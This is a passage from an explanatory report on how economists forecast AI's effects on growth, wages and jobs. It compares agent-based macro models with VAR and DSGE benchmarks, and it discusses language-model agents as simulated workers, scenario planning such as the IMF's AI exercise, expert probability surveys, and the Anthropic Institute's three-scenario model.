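| Inflation | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Government consumption | −14 | 4 | 13 |
| Exports | 10 | 47 | 62 |
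| Imports | 8 | 36 | 48 |
| Interest rate | 26 | 38 | 64 |

The agent-based model's gains over the VAR were large at three years largely because the VAR forecast poorly. The VAR's typical error for GDP at that horizon was 5.8%, compared with 2.9% for an equation that predicted GDP growth only from its own previous value. A version of the VAR that allowed for long-run relationships between the variables also forecast GDP better than the agent-based model at every horizon.

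The next table makes the same comparison with the one-variable equations, which are a harder standard to beat:

| | Agent-based, 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | DSGE, 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2 | −6 | −3 | 1 | −8 | 4 |
| Inflation | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 | −10 | −15 |
| Household consumption | −16 | −2 | 20 | 8 | 31 | 49 |
| Investment | −4 | −5 | −6 | −2 | −11 | 0 |
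| Interest rate | −4 | 2 | 0 | −148 | −201 | −180 |

The agent-based model's only statistically significant difference in this table is its small gain for inflation after one year. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) calls the Austrian study a "watershed moment". The study did show that millions of agents following simple rules can forecast about as well as standard methods, although a single equation forecasts GDP just as well.

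The main benefit of the extra detail is that the model also forecasts individual industries, but the accuracy of these forecasts varied. Over three years, its errors were 65% larger than a VAR's for information and communication and 271% larger for real estate. They were 31% larger for professional and administrative services, though that difference could be due to chance. Highfill and Samuels found heavy early use of AI in the same kinds of industry.

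### Canada and 38 OECD countries

A Canadian version did better. Poledna and Kaniovski report that its typical error in forecasting GDP three years ahead was 33% smaller than a VAR's, while the error of the Bank of Canada's main DSGE model was 34% larger than the VAR's. But the agent-based model forecast household consumption less accurately than the VAR over the first year.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, tested the Austrian model on all 38 OECD countries, with 20 starting quarters from 2013 to 2017. They also built their own version, which adds a housing market, several banks and more varied households, but has only 18 industries and one agent for every 1,000 real ones. The table shows how much smaller the typical errors were than those of a one-variable equation, in per cent:

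| | Austrian model, 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | New model, 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3 | −9 | −10 | 41 | 43 | 62 |
| Inflation | −2 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 50 | 63 |
| Household consumption | −12 | −19 | −22 | 60 | 38 | 44 |
| Government consumption | 1 | −1 | 0 | 73 | 59 | 45 |
| Investment | 30 | 28 | 31 | 62 | 57 | 58 |

The new model had smaller errors than the Austrian one in 33 of the 38 countries. However, Wiese and colleagues measured the error of each simulated run separately and took the median, whereas Poledna and colleagues averaged the runs first. When errors are measured run by run, a model with more random variation scores worse even if its average forecast is just as good. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less random variation between runs.

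### Fitting a simulation to data

Much of the new model's advantage probably comes from fitting parameters to past data. Wiese and colleagues chose the values of seven parameters this way, while Poledna and colleagues took nearly all of theirs directly from statistics.

Econometricians usually fit a model using its likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data given particular parameter values. For a regression, they can write the likelihood as a formula. In an agent-based model, countless combinations of who hired whom and who bought from which firm can produce the same GDP figure, and nobody can add up all their probabilities to get the likelihood.

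Researchers can still run the model and compare its output with the data. The simplest method is to try many random parameter values and keep those whose output comes close. Wiese and colleagues used a faster method, in which they ran the model with many random parameter values and trained a neural network to infer which values had probably produced a given output. They then gave the network the observed average growth rates of GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment from 1990 to early 2013.

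Estimating a parameter gives a range of plausible values, which can be wide. One parameter, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how far firms cut their production plans when they are short of buildings and machines. For Austria the estimate is 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the data are consistent with either almost no effect or a substantial one.

Different parameter values can fit equally well when their effects offset each other. In the earlier sketch of a slump in the invented economy, firms opened 60,000 jobs a quarter and lost one opening for every ten unemployed people. Suppose they instead open 90,000 and lose one for every five. The table shows the number of unemployed people under each pair of values, after a moderate shock and a larger one:

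| | 60,000 openings, one lost per 10 unemployed | 90,000 openings, one lost per 5 unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate shock | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| After 1 quarter | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| After 2 quarters | 237,000 | 234,000 |
| Larger shock | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| After 1 quarter | 490,000 | 510,000 |
| After 4 quarters | 454,000 | 554,000 |

Data from the first six months of the moderate shock would barely distinguish the two models. After the larger shock, one model predicts a slow recovery and the other a deepening slump.

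### Why ordinary quarters are a weak test for AI

The same problem affects the full models, because their test periods contain no shock resembling widespread automation. Some of the rules that would matter most for AI make little difference in ordinary quarters.

Wiese and colleagues included a setting in their model that lets each firm adjust its price to its own costs. The versions that forecast best had this setting switched off in all 38 countries. That may be harmless when most firms' costs rise together. But if AI cut costs in business services, firms in those versions would not directly pass on the saving, so customers would have little reason to buy more.

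Another is how much of their profits owners spend. In the Austrian model, every household spends about 94% of its income, whether from wages or dividends. Firms pay out 78% of their profits, and unemployment benefits replace 36% of gross wages. If these figures applied to the invented economy, where AI moves $18bn a year from wages to profits, displaced workers would spend about $11bn less and owners about $13bn more, ignoring taxes. Total spending would rise by about $2bn. If owners spent only half of their dividends, total spending would instead fall by about $4bn. The split between wages and profits changes little in ordinary quarters, so forecasts made then barely test the assumption about owners' spending.

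The Austrian model also has no rule for adopting AI, so an economist would have to raise output per worker by hand, as in input-output analysis. The Lucas critique can still apply to agent-based models, because people may abandon their old rules of thumb when AI changes their prospects.

### What the models have found about automation

The "Schumpeter meeting Keynes" models generate new technology. They combine Joseph Schumpeter's emphasis on innovation with John Maynard Keynes's emphasis on demand. *Agent-based Macroeconomics* (Dosi and Roventini, 2025) describes a family of models in which simple rules for firms, households and banks produce emergent effects.

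*Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies whether automation leads to mass unemployment. In the model, machine makers develop machines that let other firms produce with fewer workers. Major breakthroughs can also create new industries, whose more complex products take more stages, and so more workers, to make. Households buy basic goods first and save up for luxuries.

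Technology never puts everyone out of work in this model, because new industries keep absorbing labour and wages rise with productivity, which lets workers buy much of the extra output. Dosi and colleagues compare their assumptions to Western economies between the Second World War and the late 1970s, and warn against applying the result to today's labour markets. AI also makes it less certain that new industries will keep absorbing labour, because it might do much of the work in them from the start.

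Dosi, Pereira and colleagues explore the model further in *A complexity view on the future of work* with a meta-model, a statistical approximation that runs much faster than the simulation itself. This lets researchers check many more combinations of parameters, although a meta-model can miss sudden changes between the combinations they simulated.

More recent simulations deal with AI directly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) studies who ends up owning automated capital and which taxes reach the profits. In the main simulations, AI's owners charge fees for their technology equal to about an eighth of output. If the owners live abroad, foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. With fees of a quarter of output or more, the foreign share rises towards almost all of it. Corporate and robot taxes largely miss these fees, but a tax on AI companies' local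 revenue or on payments leaving the country reaches them.

Wossnig presents these results as comparisons between policies, not forecasts. The model assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so a slump caused by weak spending cannot occur. It is therefore more useful for studying ownership and taxes than for studying unemployment. Fofanah's simulation of AI job applicants does produce unemployment, but it covers only a small labour market.

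### Language models as simulated people

Some researchers now use large language models to make the agents' decisions. They describe a clerk's age, job, pay and prospects to the language model and ask what the clerk would do, instead of writing a rule for when the clerk retrains. Agents can then respond to circumstances that would be hard to cover with fixed rules, and give reasons in words.

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 Chinese workers this way. Each year, workers could learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or leave work. The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid tenths widened steadily, and education subsidies for low-paid workers reduced it somewhat. The result held in 30 repeated runs and with other language models making the decisions.

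Much of the widening may come from rules that Hu and colleagues set by hand. A worker who succeeds in learning new skills earns 21% more, and one who stays in a highly exposed job takes a 25% pay cut. If both started on the same wage, the first would then earn 61% more than the second. Changing the language model does not test those numbers. The simulation also has no market for goods, so it cannot show whether cheaper products create new jobs.

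Language models introduce their own biases. They simulate a displaced clerk's behavior based on their training text, which probably contains far more speculation about AI and jobs than evidence of what displaced clerks did. Agents that run on the same language model share its errors, so the errors may not average out across 1,000 workers. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of such agents developed collective biases just by interacting. An apparent emergent effect could therefore come from the language model rather than from how people would behave. Hu and colleagues also warn of invented facts, inconsistent decisions and results that are hard to reproduce.

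These simulations are also difficult to test on past data. A language model trained on text from 2025 may already include information about 2024, so a correct "forecast" for that year could be partly memory. Lee sees language-model agents as a promising way to study how labour markets respond to AI, but the agents' decisions need to match those of real workers before the simulations' aggregate results deserve much trust.

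### The dispute among economists

Many economists distrust agent-based models even when people write the rules. Assuming that everyone makes the best available choice rules out most kinds of behaviour. Without that assumption, a modeller can choose from countless rules of thumb, a situation the economist Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality". With enough adjustable rules, a model can reproduce almost any pattern in past data, so a good match is weak evidence that the model is correct.

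*Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a 2022 blog post by an economist who had reviewed at least 100 agent-based papers, argues that modellers often make more choices than they can test. Trying ten values for each of seven parameters requires ten million combinations, and 20 parameters require 10^20. The economist also complains that readers often have to study the code to find out what causes a result. Even with the code, causes can be hard to separate. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) notes that innovation, credit and government policy jointly affect unemployment and growth in that model, so changing one parameter can have complicated effects.

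Axtell and Farmer reply that conventional models also have arbitrary assumptions, often chosen because they make the equations solvable. They see agent-based models mainly as a complement to conventional ones, useful where realism matters more than simplicity. Where the two compete, they want to choose between them based on evidence. They also list forecasting and the number of possible parameter combinations among the method's unsolved challenges.

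The criticism applies less to the Austrian model. Its parameters come mostly from public data, researchers have tested its forecasts out of sample, and others can inspect and rerun it, for instance with the Bank of Italy's version, *BeforeIT.jl* (2025). But the objection about untested rules remains strong for AI, because the data contain so little of the relevant behaviour.

Axtell and Farmer describe each run as a "sufficiency theorem" because it proves that a given starting point and set of rules are enough to produce a given outcome. A run in which AI causes a slump therefore proves that a slump can follow from that starting point and those rules. Other rules might prevent it, and only evidence about how firms and households behave can show which rules are more realistic.

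## Scenario planning and expert probabilities

Governments and firms have to make decisions that will last for decades, even when there is too little evidence to say which model of AI's effects is right. Some use scenario planning, in which they describe a few different futures and look for plans that would work in most of them.

The US military, the French government and the American research institute RAND began using scenario planning in the 1950s, as Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. The oil company Shell adopted it about a decade later, and its successful response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 drew other companies' attention to the method.

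### The procedure

Practice varies, but planners usually take six steps. Here the government of the invented economy uses them to prepare for AI.

1. **Choose the decision.** The government has to decide how to support workers who lose their jobs in business services over the next ten years.
2. **List the driving forces.** These include the price of AI, regulation, consumer spending and the ageing of the population.
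3. **Pick the uncertainties that matter most.** The government picks how fast firms adopt AI and whether other industries create enough new jobs. Ageing also matters, but it is fairly predictable, so it is the same in every scenario.
4. **Write a few consistent futures.** Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four scenarios. Each has to make sense as a whole. If many people are out of work but shops are busy, for example, the scenario has to explain who is buying.
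5. **Test plans against each future.** The table below does this for two plans.
6. **Name early signs.** A jump in the share of firms using AI would point to fast adoption. If displaced workers start taking longer to find jobs, that would point to a shortage of new ones.

AI displaces 300,000 people in every scenario, over ten years if adoption is slow and over two if it is fast:

| Scenario | Displaced per year | Retraining scheme with 30,000 places a year | Income support for anyone displaced |
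|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption, enough new jobs | 30,000 | Places for everyone | Helps, at low cost |
| Slow adoption, few new jobs | 30,000 | Places for everyone, but few jobs afterwards | Helps, at a cost that rises each year |
| Fast adoption, enough new jobs | 150,000 | Places for one in five | Helps, at a high cost for a short time |
| Fast adoption, few new jobs | 150,000 | Places for one in five, and few jobs afterwards | Helps, at a high cost for years |

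Income support is useful in all four futures, so planners would call it robust. Retraining works well in only one.

Planners can also ask people to score the plans. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops about American roads, railways and ports. Each participant divided 100 points among the proposed investments by how useful they would be in one scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The organisers then compared the scores across scenarios.

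### The IMF's exercise on AI

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) held a scenario-planning exercise on AI in December 2025. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts took part, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026). The outside experts came from organisations including Google DeepMind, RAND, the Federal Reserve and several universities.

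The organisers wrote two scenarios with the same assumption about technology. AI matches human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s AI and robots are capable of most mental and physical work. This timeline came from the heads of leading AI companies. The organisers knew it was much faster than typical economic forecasts assume, but they wanted to prepare for events outside the usual range. The scenarios differ in how quickly AI spreads:

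- **Baseline diffusion.** Regulation, job protection and public opposition slow adoption. In 2027, investors begin to doubt AI companies' projections, and firms that borrowed to build data centres get into difficulty.
- **Runaway diffusion.** Firms adopt AI quickly under few legal limits. A small number of large companies dominate the technology, robots build more robots, and human workers become optional in many jobs.

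Participants split into six groups, each with one scenario and a few topics, such as trade or employment. They first worked out what would happen if governments kept their current policies, then discussed how governments might respond.

Participants expected AI to raise growth in both the slow and runaway diffusion scenarios, and more so in the runaway one. With slow diffusion, licensing rules and unions would protect older workers, so young people would bear more of the job losses. With runaway diffusion, so many households would lose income that loan defaults would threaten the banks. Participants could not say whether prices would rise or fall. Automation would push prices down by increasing supply, and job losses would do the same by reducing household spending, but higher returns would lead firms to invest more, which would push prices up.

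Their policy proposals included:

- taxing capital income and unusually high profits more as revenue from wages falls, while avoiding a crude "robot tax"
- providing income support that can expand quickly and does not depend on having had a job
- collecting better data on banks' exposure to AI companies, and making sure banks can absorb losses
- cooperating internationally on taxes and AI standards.

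Neither scenario includes a slowdown in AI progress, so the exercise did not test whether these policies would be worth their cost if progress slowed. Better data on banks probably would be worth it, but rebuilding social insurance is a much larger commitment. The name "baseline" is also unfortunate because it suggests the most likely outcome, whereas Barhoumi and colleagues attach no probability to either scenario and write that policymakers cannot assume a single baseline future for AI.

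### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

There is little evidence on how scenarios affect judgement. A review by Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments, all with students. In one, business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios. In another, psychology students who used scenarios became more sure of theirs than students who did not. The third, which Meissner and Wulf (2013) report in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, involved 252 management students. Scenario planning made them less likely to change their choice when the same options were worded differently, and they rated the quality of their decisions higher.

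Phadnis and colleagues ran experiments at three of the transport workshops, with company executives, government planners and other experts. Participants said which investments they would recommend for the next 30 years, once before the workshop and again after seeing several scenarios. At a workshop held by an ocean port, they changed 69% of their judgements, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. At another, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%.

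These experiments had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Preferring flexibility is also not always an improvement, since keeping options open can turn out worse than committing early. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that participants at four companies came to rely more on intuition, which could be good or bad.

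Organisations can also ignore the scenarios they commission. Chermack and colleagues describe how planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios in the mid-2000s that gave private and foreign space programmes a larger role. Many of the centre's leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and they replaced the scenarios with ones closer to their existing assumptions. The planners' ideas later influenced the centre's strategy, including its partnerships with industry.

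### Why detailed stories can mislead

People often find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a scenario depends on five developments, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing may still think the whole scenario will probably happen.

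The port experiment points to a related risk, that a single scenario can sway people's judgement. Phadnis and colleagues assigned each expert one scenario at random, so receiving it gave no information about how likely it was. The experts' overall recommendations still tended to move towards what suited their scenario. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. Some of this may reflect real advantages that came up in discussion. But if one scenario can sway experienced planners, a single vivid account of AI's future can probably sway its readers too.

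### Why planners avoid probabilities, and what they lose

Scenario planners often refuse to say how likely their scenarios are. Chermack and colleagues argue that people can predict at most some elements of the future, so planning should prepare an organisation for several outcomes. Another, practical worry is that managers who see a 60% probability next to one scenario will plan for that one and forget the others.

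Without probabilities, however, it is hard to decide how much to spend on preparation. Suppose the invented economy's government can spend $1bn now on a system that will save $5bn if AI displaces workers quickly and nothing if it does not. The system is worth building only if fast displacement has at least a 20% chance. A government that states no probability still judges whether the chance is that high when it decides whether to build.

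Probabilities also make forecasters accountable. If a forecaster gives many events a 20% chance and about a fifth of them happen, the forecaster's probabilities deserve some trust.

### A survey of five groups

Karger and colleagues combined scenarios with probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

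Respondents first forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything they believed into account. They then gave the probability that AI progress by the end of 2030 would best match each of three scenarios, and forecast the economy again under each one:

- **Slow.** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days.
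- **Rapid.** AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. For the main questions, respondents also gave a low and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below the low one and a 10% chance that it would fall above the high one.

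On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth, with the two groups of AI specialists combined:

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
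| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2045–49 are a better guide to the effects of very capable AI, because the rapid scenario only requires AI to reach that level by the end of 2030. An extra percentage point of growth also compounds over time. By 2050, the US economy would be 25% bigger in the economists' rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

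The economists' overall forecast for 2025–29 fits their answers for the separate scenarios. Their medians were 2.0% growth with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighted by the average probabilities, these give

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%

Leaving out the rapid scenario would lower the overall forecast by only about 0.1 points, so that forecast barely reflects what economists expect if AI advances quickly. In that case, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. They are also much less certain about growth, and their range for 2045–49 runs from 1% to 7%.

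In their written explanations, economists most often justified their modest growth forecasts by citing the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were less experienced and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for these two differences changed the main results little.

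The survey also covered six policy proposals. The economists supported retraining most (72%), while 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Some participants in the IMF exercise were more doubtful about retraining, because AI may also shrink the occupations that people retrain for.

### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues also tried to separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's low, middle and high figures, combined the distributions, and divided up the total variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the result was:

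| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

The last figure is so small because even a large disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress changes the overall growth forecast very little. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.6%.

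The 0.3% therefore depends on most economists believing that even very capable AI would add only about a percentage point to growth. For someone who expected such AI to bring growth of 20%, the probability of rapid progress would matter a great deal. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including some this extreme, and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics.

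The 16.1% probably overstates disagreement about AI's economic effects, because it includes differing views on other factors, such as ageing and trade. Karger and colleagues add that two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine different AI systems, and the method would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations suggest that most understood the scenarios in similar ways.

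### How past forecasts have fared

The survey's forecasts for 2030 are too recent to check, but some older forecasts are not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what forecasters expected with 18 months of results:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
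| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

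Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

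*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes month by month how AI could reach superhuman ability, did better than most of the formal forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. They had helped write the scenario they were grading. They could grade it only because it contained dates and numbers, and the IMF's scenarios would be much harder to grade.

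Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This is compatible with the surprisingly high revenue, since $100bn is only about 0.3% of US GDP. The forecast was also easy to get right, because growth and employment seldom change much in 18 months outside a recession. Some people who expected both slow AI progress and small economic effects were right only about the economy.

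If forecasters have been too cautious about AI, the 14% probability that economists gave rapid progress may be too low. Raising it to 50%, while keeping their growth forecasts for each scenario, would increase expected growth in 2025–29 only from 2.5% to 2.8%. A separate expert panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Economists would forecast much higher growth only if they changed their minds about how very capable AI affects the economy. Their past record is little help in judging these conditional forecasts, which nobody can check until such AI exists and firms have had time to use it.

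## Scenarios run through an economic model

The economists in the survey used their own judgement to estimate how rapid AI progress would affect growth. Other researchers turn a scenario into a few inputs, such as the share of work that firms do with AI in 2030, and use an economic model to calculate the effects on output, wages and jobs.

In the invented economy, suppose AI saves either 25% or 50% of the labour on the work firms use it for, and firms use it for either 20% or 80% of the work in business services. Wages in that industry are 24% of GDP, so adding up the savings gives these productivity gains:

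| | Used for 20% of the work | Used for 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 25% of the labour | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Saves 50% of the labour | 2.4% | 9.6% |

The largest gain is eight times the smallest, although all four input values are plausible. The calculation makes the scenarios easy to compare but provides no evidence about which inputs are right.

### The Anthropic Institute model

Korinek and colleagues published a much fuller version of this exercise in September 2026. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and has three scenarios:

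| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of work done with AI that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The publisher is an AI company, which benefits if customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy. Some inputs also come from data on how people use Claude. But the starting values for the gain per task are about a quarter of Anthropic's earlier estimates from Claude conversations, and anyone can enter different inputs in an online version of the model.

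The first three inputs largely determine the productivity gain. With the gain per task written as a natural logarithm (0.45 for a gain of 57%), the substantial scenario gives

labour share 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

The same calculation gives 0.7% for the modest scenario and 14.4% for the extreme one, a twentyfold difference, although none of the three inputs differs by more than a factor of three. The full model adds four things to this calculation.

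In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI makes a task 10% cheaper, firms buy only about 5% more of it, so they need fewer people for that task. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. Many people who lose these jobs have to find other kinds of work.

AI that works on its own needs capital such as computers and data centres. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3% more capital when the price firms pay to use it rises by 1%. Under this assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario rises by 9.7%. It would rise by 30.1% if investors supplied unlimited capital at the old price, but fall by 9.2% if they supplied only 1% more for each 1% rise in price, because owners of scarce capital would take more of the gain. Korinek and colleagues chose the 3% figure by halving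 a long-run estimate, so whether the forecast shows wages rising or falling depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI.

**Job search.** Pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly. Each year it closes half the gap to the level at which everyone would keep a job, and in the meantime firms lay people off. Laid-off workers can look for jobs outside cognitive occupations, but their search there is 17% as effective as in their own field, a figure based on how often unemployed Americans switched in the 2010s. The substantial and extreme scenarios lower it to 8% and 4%.

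How quickly pay adjusts determines whether workers suffer mainly through lower wages or through unemployment. In the extreme scenario, if pay were fully flexible, wages in cognitive occupations would be 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay were very rigid, their wages would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed.

The model keeps research spending at the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases it only by making the economy larger. New ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Those ideas do not improve AI itself, because AI progress is an input to the model. The rapid growth in this scenario therefore comes from AI spreading through existing work, and modellers have to include any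 effect of AI improving itself in that input.

### Results of the three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
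| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since they receive 45% of a GDP that is 32% larger, which equals about 60% of GDP without AI. Almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would compensate cognitive workers for their losses and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

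Smaller gains could be harder to share. Korinek and colleagues also modelled a case that combines the substantial scenario's productivity gains with the extreme scenario's disruption and a limited supply of capital. In this case, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so economic data will not distinguish them for some time, though data on AI use may do so sooner. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, this last share rises to 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one, a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years in the extreme case.

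### Running the public's expectations through the model

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. They did not ask respondents to forecast GDP.

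For each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question, they converted the answers into inputs and ran the model once. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3% to 19%.

How the survey answers are converted into model inputs matters a great deal. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers treated as 71% of cognitive work. But when people in cognitive occupations were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to do 27% of their hours. Using that figure would reduce the share of all tasks that AI could do from 44% to 17%, which is lower than even the modest scenario.

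### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission for forecasting unemployment is falling demand. Laid-off workers in the model do not cause further layoffs by spending less, so it cannot produce the slump that can emerge in an agent-based model. The 11.9% unemployment rate in the extreme scenario could therefore be too low. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would reduce unemployment.

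The scenarios also leave out robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations rises by a third because AI still cannot do those jobs while the rest of the economy becomes more productive. Robots capable of doing them would undermine that result.

In the model, a displaced office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's wage. But studies that Korinek and colleagues cite find that displaced workers usually take pay cuts of 10–20% when they find new jobs. The model also omits financial crises, political reactions and catastrophic risks.

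Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others felt the modest one understated effects already visible in data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

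### What makes growth explosive

The 15% growth in the extreme scenario would fade once AI had spread through cognitive work, because people would still have to do all other work. Economists get lasting growth at such rates by assuming that AI can eventually do all work.

The 2024 model by Korinek and Suh ranks tasks by how much computing power they require. As computing power grows, machines take over harder tasks, and in the main scenario they can do everything within 20 years. Cunningham reports that growth then reaches about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Everyone still has a job, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. In the model's business-as-usual scenario, tasks have no maximum difficulty, so some work always remains beyond AI.

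Replacing people removes the usual brake on investment. In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines need no people, twice as many of them produce twice as much, and

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per $1 of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose the economy invests 25% of its output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If $1 of machines produces $0.30 of output a year, growth is 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 2.5%. If the same machines produce $1 a year, growth is 20%. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

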